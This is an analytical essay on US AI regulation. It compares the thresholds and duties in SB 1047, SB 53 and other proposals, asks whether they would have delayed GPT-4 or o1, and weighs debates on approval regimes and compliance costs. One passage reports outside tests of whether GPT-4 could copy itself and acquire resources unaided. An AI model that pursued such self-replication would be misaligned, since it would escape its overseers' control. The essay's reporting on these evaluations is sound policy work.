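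The $100 million test would probably have made little difference at 2024 prices, but it would have begun to exempt models as computing became cheaper. During training, an H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, and the model is covered. If the price drops below about $1.45 an hour, the same training run costs less than $100 million and the model is exempt. From then on, the cost test would have set the real threshold, and the number of operations needed to reach it would have risen every time computing became cheaper.

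### The revenue test in SB 53

SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with no cost test. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The strictest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

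Legislators narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), they raised the revenue figure from $100 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer.

SB 53's revenue test would have exempted OpenAI, then the leading developer, from the law's strictest duties when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, unless the law treated Microsoft, its main investor, as an affiliate. This would have been true even under a compute threshold low enough to include GPT-4. Press reports put OpenAI's 2022 revenue at about $30 million, and a new company can build an important model before it has much income. Google and Meta would have met the revenue threshold in any year.

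### The stricter proposals

Some advocates wanted a much wider definition. The Center for AI Policy (2023), a new advocacy group in Washington, announced that it would seek a federal authority to license frontier AI. Its definition covered any model that met at least one of several tests, such as scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects, or being trained on at least a trillion tokens. Other tests were based on model size and training cost. Online commenters on the announcement gave the size threshold as either 70 or 80 billion parameters, and a critic who thought cost was the most sensible test favoured a threshold of $10 million.

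The Center initially said that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Critics replied that the token test alone would cover nearly every language model released in the previous six months, including Llama, MPT, Falcon, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder. Thomas Larsen, the Center's executive director, then dropped that test and promised to exempt existing open models, but kept the test based on MMLU scores. He explained that Llama 2, then the best open model, scored 68.9%. He saw little point in regulating weaker models, since people could simply use Llama 2, but thought that somebody might develop a stronger model into something dangerous.

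By mid-2024, a score of 70% no longer indicated an advanced model. Developers published the scores below, and the compute figures come from the formula above.

| Model | Released | MMLU score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 75.2% | Not published |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 71.3% | 4 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 82.0% | Not published |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 74.2% | 8 × 10²³ |
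| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 76.9% | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B were among the cheaper models in their families. They can run on a good laptop, and Google trained Gemma 2 9B with less than 1/200 of the compute in the American threshold. Larsen said the Center could raise its proposed threshold before a law passed, so the original number might never have become law. If Congress had enacted that number in 2023 and left it unchanged, the licensing authority would have had power over a large part of ordinary language-model development within a year.

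The Center's model bill of April 2024 replaced the single definition with tiers. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz 2024) reviews it section by section. A system trained with less than 10²⁴ operations began as low-concern and faced no restrictions. A system above that threshold was medium-concern, and its developer had to register the training plan, test the system every month and stop if it reached 80% on any of several listed benchmarks. High-concern systems needed permits. Existing systems were exempt, and developers of some specialised tools, such as those for weather forecasting and fraud detection, could use a short application form.

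Llama 3 70B, released nine days after the Center announced the bill, took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it would have been classed as at least medium-concern. DeepSeek-V3 and even the small Qwen3-8B would have been too. Mowshowitz, who defended SB 1047, thought the 10²⁴ threshold was too low.

The high-concern tier matters more for the historical claim. It included any system with capabilities "at or very near the frontier of AI development" that posed threats nobody yet fully understood. This part of the definition tracked the frontier as it advanced and didn't depend on compute, so it would very probably have covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning models, such as o1, that a 10²⁶ threshold probably missed.

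The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023) shows a scheme between these two approaches. It used 10²⁶ operations as one trigger for its third level, alongside descriptions of dangerous capabilities. Its second level had no compute trigger and covered systems that showed early signs of danger, such as giving bioweapon instructions too unreliable to be useful. These systems would have required registration and safety audits by national authorities. The number of 2023 models covered would have depended on who judged whether a model showed such signs.

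No legislature adopted any of these schemes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most pro-regulatory state bills have likewise won little support, while more modest ones that follow existing industry practice have become law. The Center for AI Policy kept revising its bill, and its *Model Legislation* (2025) bases permits on independent private audits.

### How thresholds age

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations goes out of date as computing becomes cheaper, because developers the legislators never had in mind can afford to cross it. If the price of an operation fell by 30% a year, a training run that cost $140 million in 2024 would cost about $34 million in 2028. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* describes how this could happen quickly. If pretraining stopped producing large gains, the leading companies would need fewer of the best chips for it, prices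 would fall, and new companies could catch up, some of them founded by researchers leaving the leaders. A law written for three or four very rich companies would then apply to many more. SB 53's revenue test protects most newcomers from its heaviest duties, and SB 1047's cost test would have protected them too.

Thresholds also fail when developers improve their models without using more training compute. DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case, since it roughly equalled o1 while staying below even the European threshold. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, but this helps only if there is enough of it to push the total above the threshold. Reasoning models also perform better by using more compute while they answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. Developers use existing models to write training examples for new ones, and SB 53's definition doesn't mention the compute spent on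 this.

In 2024, Alexander wrote in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that GPT-4 did not qualify under SB 1047 but that GPT-5 probably would. Epoch AI later argued that OpenAI had trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because it was getting better results from post-training. GPT-5 may therefore have stayed below the bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, contrary to Alexander's prediction. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal commentary, argues more generally that more efficient training can leave a threshold with little connection to what the regulator cares about.

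Regulators can still learn something from a model's training compute. Grok 3 used more than twenty times as much compute as GPT-4, so large-scale training did not stop when reasoning models arrived. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* accepts that existing thresholds would keep working if scaling pretraining again became the main source of progress. Third Way, a Washington think tank, notes that compute is the most common basis for legal definitions of frontier models. It thinks the exact definition matters less than whether a policy covers the most worrying capabilities without holding back development.

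Correcting one of these failures makes the other worse. A higher threshold spares new companies but misses more reasoning models, while a lower one catches those models along with many harmless ones. A participant in the Center for AI Policy discussion gave an example in which a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, and better methods double the value of each operation every year. After ten years, 10²⁴ operations would be enough for a dangerous model, because ten doublings multiply the value of each operation by about a thousand. A fixed threshold that is still safe in ten years must therefore start very low, and it would soon cover most people who work with language models.

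Measuring ability directly avoids the problem with compute, but a fixed score can become outdated even faster, as the MMLU test shows. Thresholds therefore need updating, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that legislation is generally harder to pass than an agency rule. The executive order gave the Secretary of Commerce the job of replacing its thresholds, whereas California's legislators kept control of theirs.

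### Covered models and blocked models

Coverage determines which developers have duties, but those duties may not stop any development. Larsen wrote that his own very wide definition described the models over which the new authority would have legal power, and he expected a fast track to let through those that were clearly harmless. The early text of SB 1047 similarly exempted developers who could give reasonable assurance that a covered model lacked hazardous capabilities. The executive order required the developer of a covered model to send reports to the government but let it continue training.

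The comparison is more decisive when a model falls outside a law. SB 1047 could not have blocked GPT-4 directly, whatever duties it imposed, because GPT-4 was too small to be covered. If the bill had prevented GPT-4, it would have done so indirectly, for example by making investors lose interest in large models.

The table is limited because companies built all these models without the proposed rules in force. Under those rules, some developers might have stayed just below a threshold to avoid the duties, and the law would then have changed models it did not cover.

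A law that covers a model comes much closer to blocking it if the law requires approval. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have required separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the trained model and its deployment. If that bill had covered o1, OpenAI would have had to wait for an official decision before training the model, whereas coverage under SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish a safety framework but let it start training the same day.

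## Would the duties have prevented reasoning models and other recent gains?

A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed GPT-4 and probably o1, so its duties would hardly have affected them. We can see what the duties would have done to such models by supposing that each kind of rule took effect in January 2022 and covered every leading model. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3 but had not finished training GPT-4. The test cases are GPT-4 (March 2023), o1 (September 2024) and the AI agents of 2026, which can work for hours on a programming or research task with little help.

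### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 puts most of its duties on large frontier developers. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, these developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if the model has them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

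None of these duties requires a developer to wait for government approval. Developers can publish the transparency report on the same day as the model, and the Office of Emergency Services receives reports but does not approve models. The law also sets no minimum level of safety. It "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

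The duty to follow the framework comes closest to stopping a project. If a company promises in its framework to halt training at a certain level of danger, the promise becomes a legal obligation. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, which is 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

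If SB 53 had been in force from January 2022, OpenAI would have needed a safety framework about 20 months before Anthropic published the first prominent one. Writing it would have taken some of a small safety team's time, but training could have continued meanwhile. OpenAI published a system card, which describes a model's risks and tests, with both GPT-4 and o1. SB 53 accepts a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information.

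The transparency report covers matters such as supported languages, intended uses and risk assessments. It does not have to explain how the developer trained the model, and developers may redact trade secrets. These limits weigh against a possible objection that disclosure would have revealed the method behind o1 to rivals and so made it less worth developing.

The agents of 2026 need no supposition, because SB 53 was already in force when American companies released them.

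### The months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4

OpenAI's conduct in 2022 is the best evidence of what a testing duty would have added. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then spent more than six months trying to make it safer. It recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help, and found early versions ineffective at it. No law required any of this. Because the example dates from 2022, it doesn't assume that the practices of 2025 existed earlier.

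A testing duty delays a release only if the required tests take longer than the developer would have waited anyway:

extra delay = max(0, months the tests take − months the developer would have waited)

Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, about six months after OpenAI finished training the model. If OpenAI could have run compulsory tests alongside its other work, three months of testing would not have delayed this first public use, and nine months would have delayed it by about three. Few tests for dangerous capabilities existed in 2022, so if a law had required good ones, someone would have had to develop them first.

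Even then, the delay would have been to the release, and OpenAI's researchers could work on later models while others tested GPT-4.

Some evidence suggests that releasing a model later slows the wider field. OpenAI asked forecasters how its choices about GPT-4's release might speed up a race between developers. The GPT-4 system card reports that they expected waiting another six months to reduce the acceleration, though nobody has been able to check this prediction. A released model gives rivals a target and shows investors what is possible, so a testing rule that delayed releases could slow progress elsewhere without stopping any research.

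OpenAI has not published how long it waited after training o1 to release it. It tested the model before the preview and rated it a "medium" risk for chemical and biological weapons on its own scale. Its policy at the time allowed the release of models rated medium or lower. A law that required similar tests and applied a similar standard would also have allowed o1's release.

### Two versions of SB 1047

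SB 1047 would have made testing compulsory, and its early drafts also required a safety assessment before training. The April 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to decide, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as enabling a weapon that causes mass casualties. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications to the model. It then had to certify the basis for its conclusion, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

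Developers could use a shortcut for a model that would perform worse than an existing safe model on every relevant benchmark and be no more capable overall. This was of little use to a company trying to build the best model in the world.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it protected the model against theft, was able to shut it down, and wrote a safety protocol naming specific tests and the results that would show the model was safe. It also had to follow all relevant guidance, including the Frontier Model Division's. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm still remained, the developer could not train the model.

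Legislators weakened the determination in stages. A marked-up text in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) renames it a "limited duty exemption" and makes it optional. In a later draft, the Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", which is easier to meet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described its amended version as requiring governance programmes before training and risk assessments afterwards. The version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), contains neither the determination nor the exemption.

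| Stage | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047, final | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Decide whether a positive safety determination is possible. If not, adopt a protocol, security measures and a means of shutdown, and do not train if an unreasonable risk remains | Adopt a protocol, security measures and a means of shutdown | No separate duty for each model |
| Before release | Test and add safeguards if there is no determination. Do not release if an unreasonable risk remains | Assess the model and add safeguards. Do not release it, or use it beyond training and evaluation, if an unreasonable risk remains | Publish a transparency report by the day of release |
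| Outside check | Certification to a new state division | Annual independent audit from 2026 and statements to the attorney general | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services |

The April draft is therefore the one that would have affected training itself. In early 2022 OpenAI could hardly have sworn that GPT-4 would not even come close to a hazardous capability after experts had modified it. It would probably have had to name tests that mostly did not exist and wait for any guidance from the new office instead. But the draft let the developer, rather than an official, judge whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, and few people at OpenAI would have judged GPT-4's risk to be so. The draft would more plausibly have delayed GPT-4 by some months than prevented it.

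The penalties would have encouraged caution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes fines of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A court could also have ordered the developer to delete the model. The state could have used these remedies only after harm or where there was an imminent threat to public safety, not just because a developer had started a large training run.

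The final bill could still have affected training. The protocol had to set out how the developer would take reasonable care to avoid "producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and an attorney general could have argued that a reckless training run broke that duty. A court could also have acted before any harm occurred. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gives the example of a court ordering a developer to mitigate an unreasonable risk before continuing to distribute a model commercially. It is hard to see what grounds a court would have had for such an order over GPT-4 or o1, both of which OpenAI had tested.

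The rule on internal use could have mattered more. Under the final text, a developer had to assess a model before using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. In 2022 this would have delayed research very little, because GPT-4 could do only a small part of the work of building its successor. By 2026 companies were using their agents to write the code behind the next generation of models. Having to wait for a safety assessment before doing so would have delayed the research itself, and so might have slowed capability gains as well as releases. SB 53 has no such waiting period and only requires summaries of a developer's assessments of internal risks.

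### An FDA for AI

An approval rule differs from all these because someone outside the company has to say yes. Tegmark and Ball debated such a rule in November 2025 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

Governments require companies that make medicines or aircraft to satisfy independent experts that a product is safe enough before they sell it, and Tegmark sees no reason to treat AI differently. He does not ask for proof that nothing can go wrong. A drug company measures the side effects and benefits in a clinical trial, and experts with no money at stake decide whether the benefits are greater. For nuclear reactors, he says, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building.

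Tegmark puts the burden on the company because governments cannot list every possible harm beforehand. His example is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused babies to be born with missing limbs. A ban on medicines that cause missing limbs would not have stopped another medicine that damaged the kidneys, but a trial can reveal effects that nobody predicted. He wrongly says that thalidomide harmed over 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is about 10,000 babies worldwide, and the real history helps his argument, because very few of them were American as the FDA had not approved the drug.

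The requirements would be stricter for systems that could do more harm. Translation software would face very light requirements, while a system able to design proteins or DNA would face close scrutiny. Tegmark expects only the race to superintelligence to slow noticeably, because nobody could yet show that a superintelligent system was safe.

Ball agrees that lawsuits are a poor remedy for the worst harms, because a pandemic could cause damage far greater than any company's assets. He also thinks governments will eventually adopt standards for AI, over a decade or more. But he doubts that anyone can write good ones in advance for such a general technology. People use the same AI model for law, medicine and programming, so its regulator would need either very narrow powers or extremely wide ones, and he expects politics would make them wide. He thinks workable standards come from experience,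 after people have used a technology and courts have dealt with the harm it caused.

Tegmark replies that this approach worked for fire and cars, but stops working once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is unacceptable. People aren't allowed to buy hydrogen bombs on the basis that they can be sued for any harm, and he can't start plutonium research at MIT just by promising to be careful. He puts superintelligence in the same category. He thinks controllable tools, such as self-driving cars and the protein-folding system AlphaFold, can develop under ordinary liability. If superintelligence took 20 years instead of three, he would consider the delay worthwhile.

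This is a strong argument about irreversible harm, but it depends on being able to tell useful tools from dangerous systems. That is easy with AlphaFold, which does one thing. GPT-4, o1 and the agents of 2026 are general, and the skills that make them useful to a biologist could also help someone make a weapon. A regulator would need tests to decide which requirements applied to these systems, so Ball's problem of writing standards in advance applies here too.

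Ball also predicts that legislators trying to ban superintelligence would be unable to define it, so they would ban the model two generations ahead, or "GPT N+2". With GPT-5 as the current model, they would allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7. Yet the forbidden model might solve old problems in mathematics and speed up science without threatening anyone, and he expects such a system by about 2030. By the same formula, a law written in January 2022, when GPT-3 was the last full generation, would have allowed GPT-4 and forbidden GPT-5. Whether it allowed o1, which came between them, would have depended on the drafting.

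He also argues that researchers cannot determine whether a system is safe just by speculating, and have to build it, or large parts of it, and study it under restrictions. If a ban exempts an approved group for this purpose, that group gets a monopoly, which he considers dangerous in itself.

The claim that the duties would have prevented reasoning models is a good objection to a rule that requires approval before training, but a much weaker objection to one that requires approval before release. Drug companies make and test a medicine before the FDA approves it for sale. If an AI regulator had worked the same way, OpenAI could have trained o1, studied it and then applied for permission to release it. The capability gain would have occurred even if the regulator had refused.

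Tegmark and Ball are closer on testing than their debate suggests. Ball said the companies would probably run a test without a law requiring it if Tegmark could describe one that would reassure him and enough credible people supported it. But when no such test exists, Tegmark would make the developer wait, while Ball would generally let it go ahead and hold it liable for reckless or grossly negligent conduct.

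In January 2022 there were very few such tests, so the effect of a rule requiring approval before training would have depended heavily on the officials' attitude. They might have approved GPT-4 after some months because GPT-3 was not very dangerous. o1 would have been harder to approve because its improvements were largest in areas such as mathematics and science, including biology. A cautious official would have had good reason to hold it back until there was a convincing test of whether it could help with weapons.

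In terms of the four factors, o1 would have had a high chance of being blocked, and other American laboratories would have faced the same official, which leaves foreign developers as the possible source of reasoning models. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after the o1 preview, but it had the preview as an example and might have taken much longer without it. An approval rule could therefore plausibly have delayed reasoning models by a year or more. To prevent them until now, officials would have had to keep refusing approval for more than two years after the actual date of the o1 preview, and nobody abroad could have found the method in that time.

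The agents of 2026 build on reasoning models, so any delay to o1 would have delayed them too, and they might also have needed their own permits.

### A pause and an open-ended ban

The March 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute mainly called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, during which laboratories and outside experts would develop shared safety protocols. It explicitly did not call for a halt to AI development in general, although people often treat it as a proposal to stop AI.

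A fixed-length pause delays a project by at most the length of the pause, plus the time it takes to restart. If a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-3 had begun in January 2022, OpenAI would have finished training GPT-4 by about February 2023 instead of August 2022. With the same testing period, it would have released the model around September 2023. The delay would probably have been shorter, because engineers could have prepared data and software during the pause.

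The pause the letter requested would have come too late to affect GPT-4 and might have had little effect on OpenAI's next models. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in April 2023 that it was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Research on reasoning could have continued with models no more powerful than GPT-4. A six-month pause from March 2023 might therefore have delayed o1 by zero to six months, moving its preview to March 2025 at the latest.

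The words "at least" allow a much stricter reading. The letter also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. If this were a legal condition, it would have no end date. The Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence also sets conditions without an end date, requiring scientific consensus and public support.

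How long such a ban lasts depends on how likely people are to meet its condition. If the chance is p in each year, the chance that the ban is still in force after n years is:

P(still in force) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a ban that began in January 2022 had a 50% chance of ending each year, it would have about a 3% chance of lasting five years. If the yearly chance were 10%, it would have a 59% chance of lasting that long, and would more likely than not have prevented the recent gains if it also held abroad. Ball's point about building applies here too, because scientists may never agree that a system is safe if the law forbids them to build one. They could still study weaker models, but they would also have to agree on whether the results apply to the banned systems.

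The scope of the ban matters as much as its length. Tegmark helped write a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches human abilities. By that definition, he puts GPT-4 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 57%. If officials had used it, a ban on superintelligence passed in 2022 would not have covered GPT-4 or o1. A ban that prevented both models and the agents that followed would have needed the scope of the 2023 letter, which covered anything more powerful than the current best model, and the open-ended condition of the 2025 statement.

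### How o1 changed Ball's mind

When Ball opposed SB 1047 in the spring of 2024, the leading models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3. Supporters of the bill argued that the next tenfold increase in pretraining compute would produce models able to help with biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. Ball told Tegmark that this hadn't been clear to him, because pretraining teaches a model to predict text from the internet, and he did not see why getting better at that would enable it to help build a weapon.

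Ball had also said he would change his mind if a model could demonstrably reason through a problem in deliberate steps. OpenAI previewed o1 about two and a half weeks before Newsom vetoed the bill. As Ball tells it, the model performed much better in cybersecurity, mathematics and several sciences, including biology. He could now describe how a model could lead to a pandemic by reasoning about biology, using specialised tools such as AlphaFold, and helping somebody make a virus that then spreads by itself. He still thought this unlikely, but more likely than before, and he thought the possible harm was large enough to justify some targeted regulation. He supported SB 53 a year later, both because the bill was narrower and because the facts had changed.

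His account is evidence for waiting to legislate. SB 53, which California's legislators wrote after o1, counts reinforcement learning towards its main compute threshold, which SB 1047 did not. The people who expected danger from more pretraining also misjudged how the new abilities would arrive. Ball told 80,000 Hours that we are still far from understanding what AI's longer-term problems will look like, and that "regulation invites path dependency".

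But o1 also shows the risk of waiting. Ball had good technical reasons for his doubts, but evidence against them arrived within months. An earlier analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a warning that early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence may leave no time to respond if capabilities jump suddenly.

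Some parts of a rule depend on such predictions more than others. The final SB 1047 would have required developers to test whether models could help with mass-casualty weapons, and that duty makes as much sense for a reasoning model as for a larger GPT-4. Its compute threshold was a guess about where danger would come from, and that guess turned out to be poor. The positive safety determination would have required a similar guess from the developer. In early 2024, an honest engineer who reasoned as Ball did might have certified that a planned model would be safe, and been wrong for the same reason. The April draft allowed for good-faith errors if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it met the other requirements.

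The evidence that changed Ball's mind existed only because OpenAI had built o1 and published its results. If an approval rule or an open-ended ban had stopped the model, the case for regulating it would have remained as speculative as he thought it was in spring 2024.

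## How much money and time do safety duties take?

Safety duties that cannot block a model still take money and staff time, and they would delay an advance if they took enough of either. Much of the public argument about how much they take concerns an estimate Scott Alexander published in 2025 and Rohit Krishnan's criticism of it.

### Alexander's estimate

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander starts with the cost of testing whether a model can hack infrastructure or help make biological weapons. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on public models. He guesses that METR spends $5 million a year and Apollo spends $15 million. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work itself, because companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits.

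Alexander then compares this with the cost of training GPT-6, which he expected to be $25 billion to $75 billion. The testing comes to 0.1% of the lower figure. People he asked at AI laboratories said most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He expects the next round of proposals to ask for outside safety audits and a way to verify where chips are, and he estimates that these would add perhaps another 1%.

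He applies the result to the race with China, in which he thinks America has about ten times as much compute. If every training run costs 2% more, the same money buys a slightly smaller run, and America's lead falls from tenfold to about 9.8-fold (10 ÷ 1.02).

Alexander's inputs are rough because the nonprofits' budgets are guesses, the training cost was a forecast, and the tenfold allowance comes from informal conversations with unnamed people. He considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten, in which case a single 10% burden would reduce America's lead over China to about 9.1-fold. He concedes that ten such burdens together might decide a close race, and by the same arithmetic they would reduce the lead to about 3.9-fold. But he argues that chip exports matter far more, citing a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling China advanced American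 chips would cut the lead to about twofold.

The percentage also depends heavily on the year. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so $25 million of testing would have added up to a quarter to that bill. The real addition would probably have been smaller, since OpenAI already tested GPT-4 voluntarily. The 1% figure is for the very large training runs Alexander expected after 2025, so defenders of earlier laws would need to recalculate it for 2022.

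### Krishnan's objection

Krishnan argues in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that the estimate works only if safety work is completely separable from the rest of a company's work, which he thinks is never true. He says new duties add "coordination friction", which slows the cycle of trying something and improving it.

His example is Facebook's legal department, which he says employs around 2,000 of the company's 80,000 staff, or 2.5%. He thinks the department strains the business by far more than 2.5%, but accepts that it also prevents harm and that Facebook presumably considers the slowdown worthwhile. He also worries that the brilliant 22-year-olds whom labs want to hire may not be interested in compliance. He thinks these effects compound through a company's culture, hiring and legal uncertainty until they exceed the direct costs.

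Alexander replied that his estimate already included friction. He said the money alone came to 0.1% or 0.2%, and he had multiplied that by ten to cover complexity, staff and delay, so adding friction again would count it twice. Krishnan accepted 1% to 2% as an insider's view of the extra cost, but said Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while he saw it as "a structural limit on velocity".

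Alexander is right about the double counting if the question is cost. But expressing delay as a share of training costs requires putting a price on a lost week, and a company may not be able to make up the week by spending that amount. For example, buying more chips won't help researchers who are waiting for a colleague to approve an experiment.

The Facebook example does not show how large the slowdown is, because Krishnan gives the legal department's share of the staff but does not measure the strain. He later said he had pieced together the figure of 2,000 and that it includes people who are not attorneys. A company like Facebook also needs lawyers for advertising, privacy, competition and employment cases around the world, whereas SB 53 requires only a few documents. A reader who knows researchers in several specialties also disputed the point about hiring, telling Krishnan that compliance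 work on frontier models is mostly applied research on evaluations, which people are generally happy to do.

### Turning a cost into a delay

A simple model shows why the disagreement matters. Suppose the compute a developer can afford for its largest training run grows fivefold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the recent trend. If new duties raise the cost of a run by a share c, the developer has to wait until its budget has grown by a factor of 1 + c before it can afford the run it had planned. The wait t, in years, satisfies 5ᵗ = 1 + c, so:

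delay in days = 365 × ln(1 + c) / ln 5

where ln is the natural logarithm. An extra cost of 1% gives a delay of about 2 days, and 10% gives about 22 days. The delay does not build up. If the extra cost and the growth rate stay the same, the developer is 22 days late in the first year and still 22 days late in the tenth.

If the duties slow the work itself, the delay keeps growing:

lag in days = share of speed lost × days elapsed

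A laboratory that does 10% less work each day falls about 110 days behind after three years and about 220 days behind after six.

An approval period can cause a fixed delay or one that grows with each model. Suppose a regulator takes 30 days to approve each model. If the company develops the next model while it waits, each release is 30 days late. If the company can't start the next model until the regulator has approved the last one, the delay reaches 300 days by the tenth model.

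| Burden | Resulting delay |
|---|---|
| Training runs cost 1% more | 2 days |
| Training runs cost 2% more | 4 to 5 days |
| Training runs cost 10% more | 22 days |
| Training runs cost 25% more | 51 days |
| Work is 1% slower for three years | 11 days |
| Work is 10% slower for three years | 110 days |
| 30-day approvals, with work continuing | 30 days |
| 30-day approvals, with each of ten models waiting for the last | 300 days |

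If safety duties only cost money, Alexander's conclusion holds even if his estimate is off by a factor of ten, because a three-week delay is too short to determine whether an advance exists today. The formula may also overstate the delay, since a company with rich investors could pay 1% more and train on the same day as it would have otherwise.

If Krishnan is right that friction limits speed, much smaller percentages matter. Over three years, a 1% loss of speed causes about five times as much delay as a 1% increase in cost. A 10% loss of speed would be a serious setback. If it also applied to the growth of compute, it would shrink a tenfold lead over an unaffected rival to about sixfold after three years.

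A disclosure rule is unlikely to cause a loss that large. In a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, that loss would be like losing the work of 100, and writing the documents SB 53 requires doesn't take that many people. A rule that makes staff wait for permission at several stages of each project could more plausibly cause it.

### Official and industry estimates

There seems to be no official estimate of what SB 53 or the final RAISE Act costs developers, but California's legislature did look at SB 53's cost to the state. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. These figures were for the July 2025 version of the bill, under which developers would have reported incidents to the attorney general.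 The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeats them for the September version, although that version has developers report to the Office of Emergency Services instead. It also quotes the bill's sponsors, who called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, large developers pay shares of all the operating expenses of the state's new office. If the office cost $20 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $4 million. The other new costs should be modest for the leading companies. The legislature found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks, and the Act accepts system cards, as SB 53 does.

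The closest thing to an official figure for developers comes from the federal Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule to carry out President Biden's executive order. It would have made developers above certain thresholds notify the bureau every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies involved. It projected no more than 15 of them, all "well-resourced technology companies", according to *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each per year.

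*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association all told the bureau in their comments that this estimate was far too low. It also cites Peko Wan, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. President Trump rescinded the order before the bureau adopted the rule, so nobody counted the actual hours.

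Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and distrusts official paperwork estimates in general. He cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, which found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. He instead asked chatbots to estimate the hours while acting as compliance officers. The estimates for the first year of the federal rule were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude.

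*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) used the same method on the June 2025 version of the RAISE bill. The chatbots' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. That version included regular outside audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, so complying with the final Act should take less time.

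A chatbot's guess is poor evidence about a company's workload, and Rinehart calls his estimates "heroic". But he was arguing against the bill, and even his highest figure amounts to the work of less than one and a half full-time employees.

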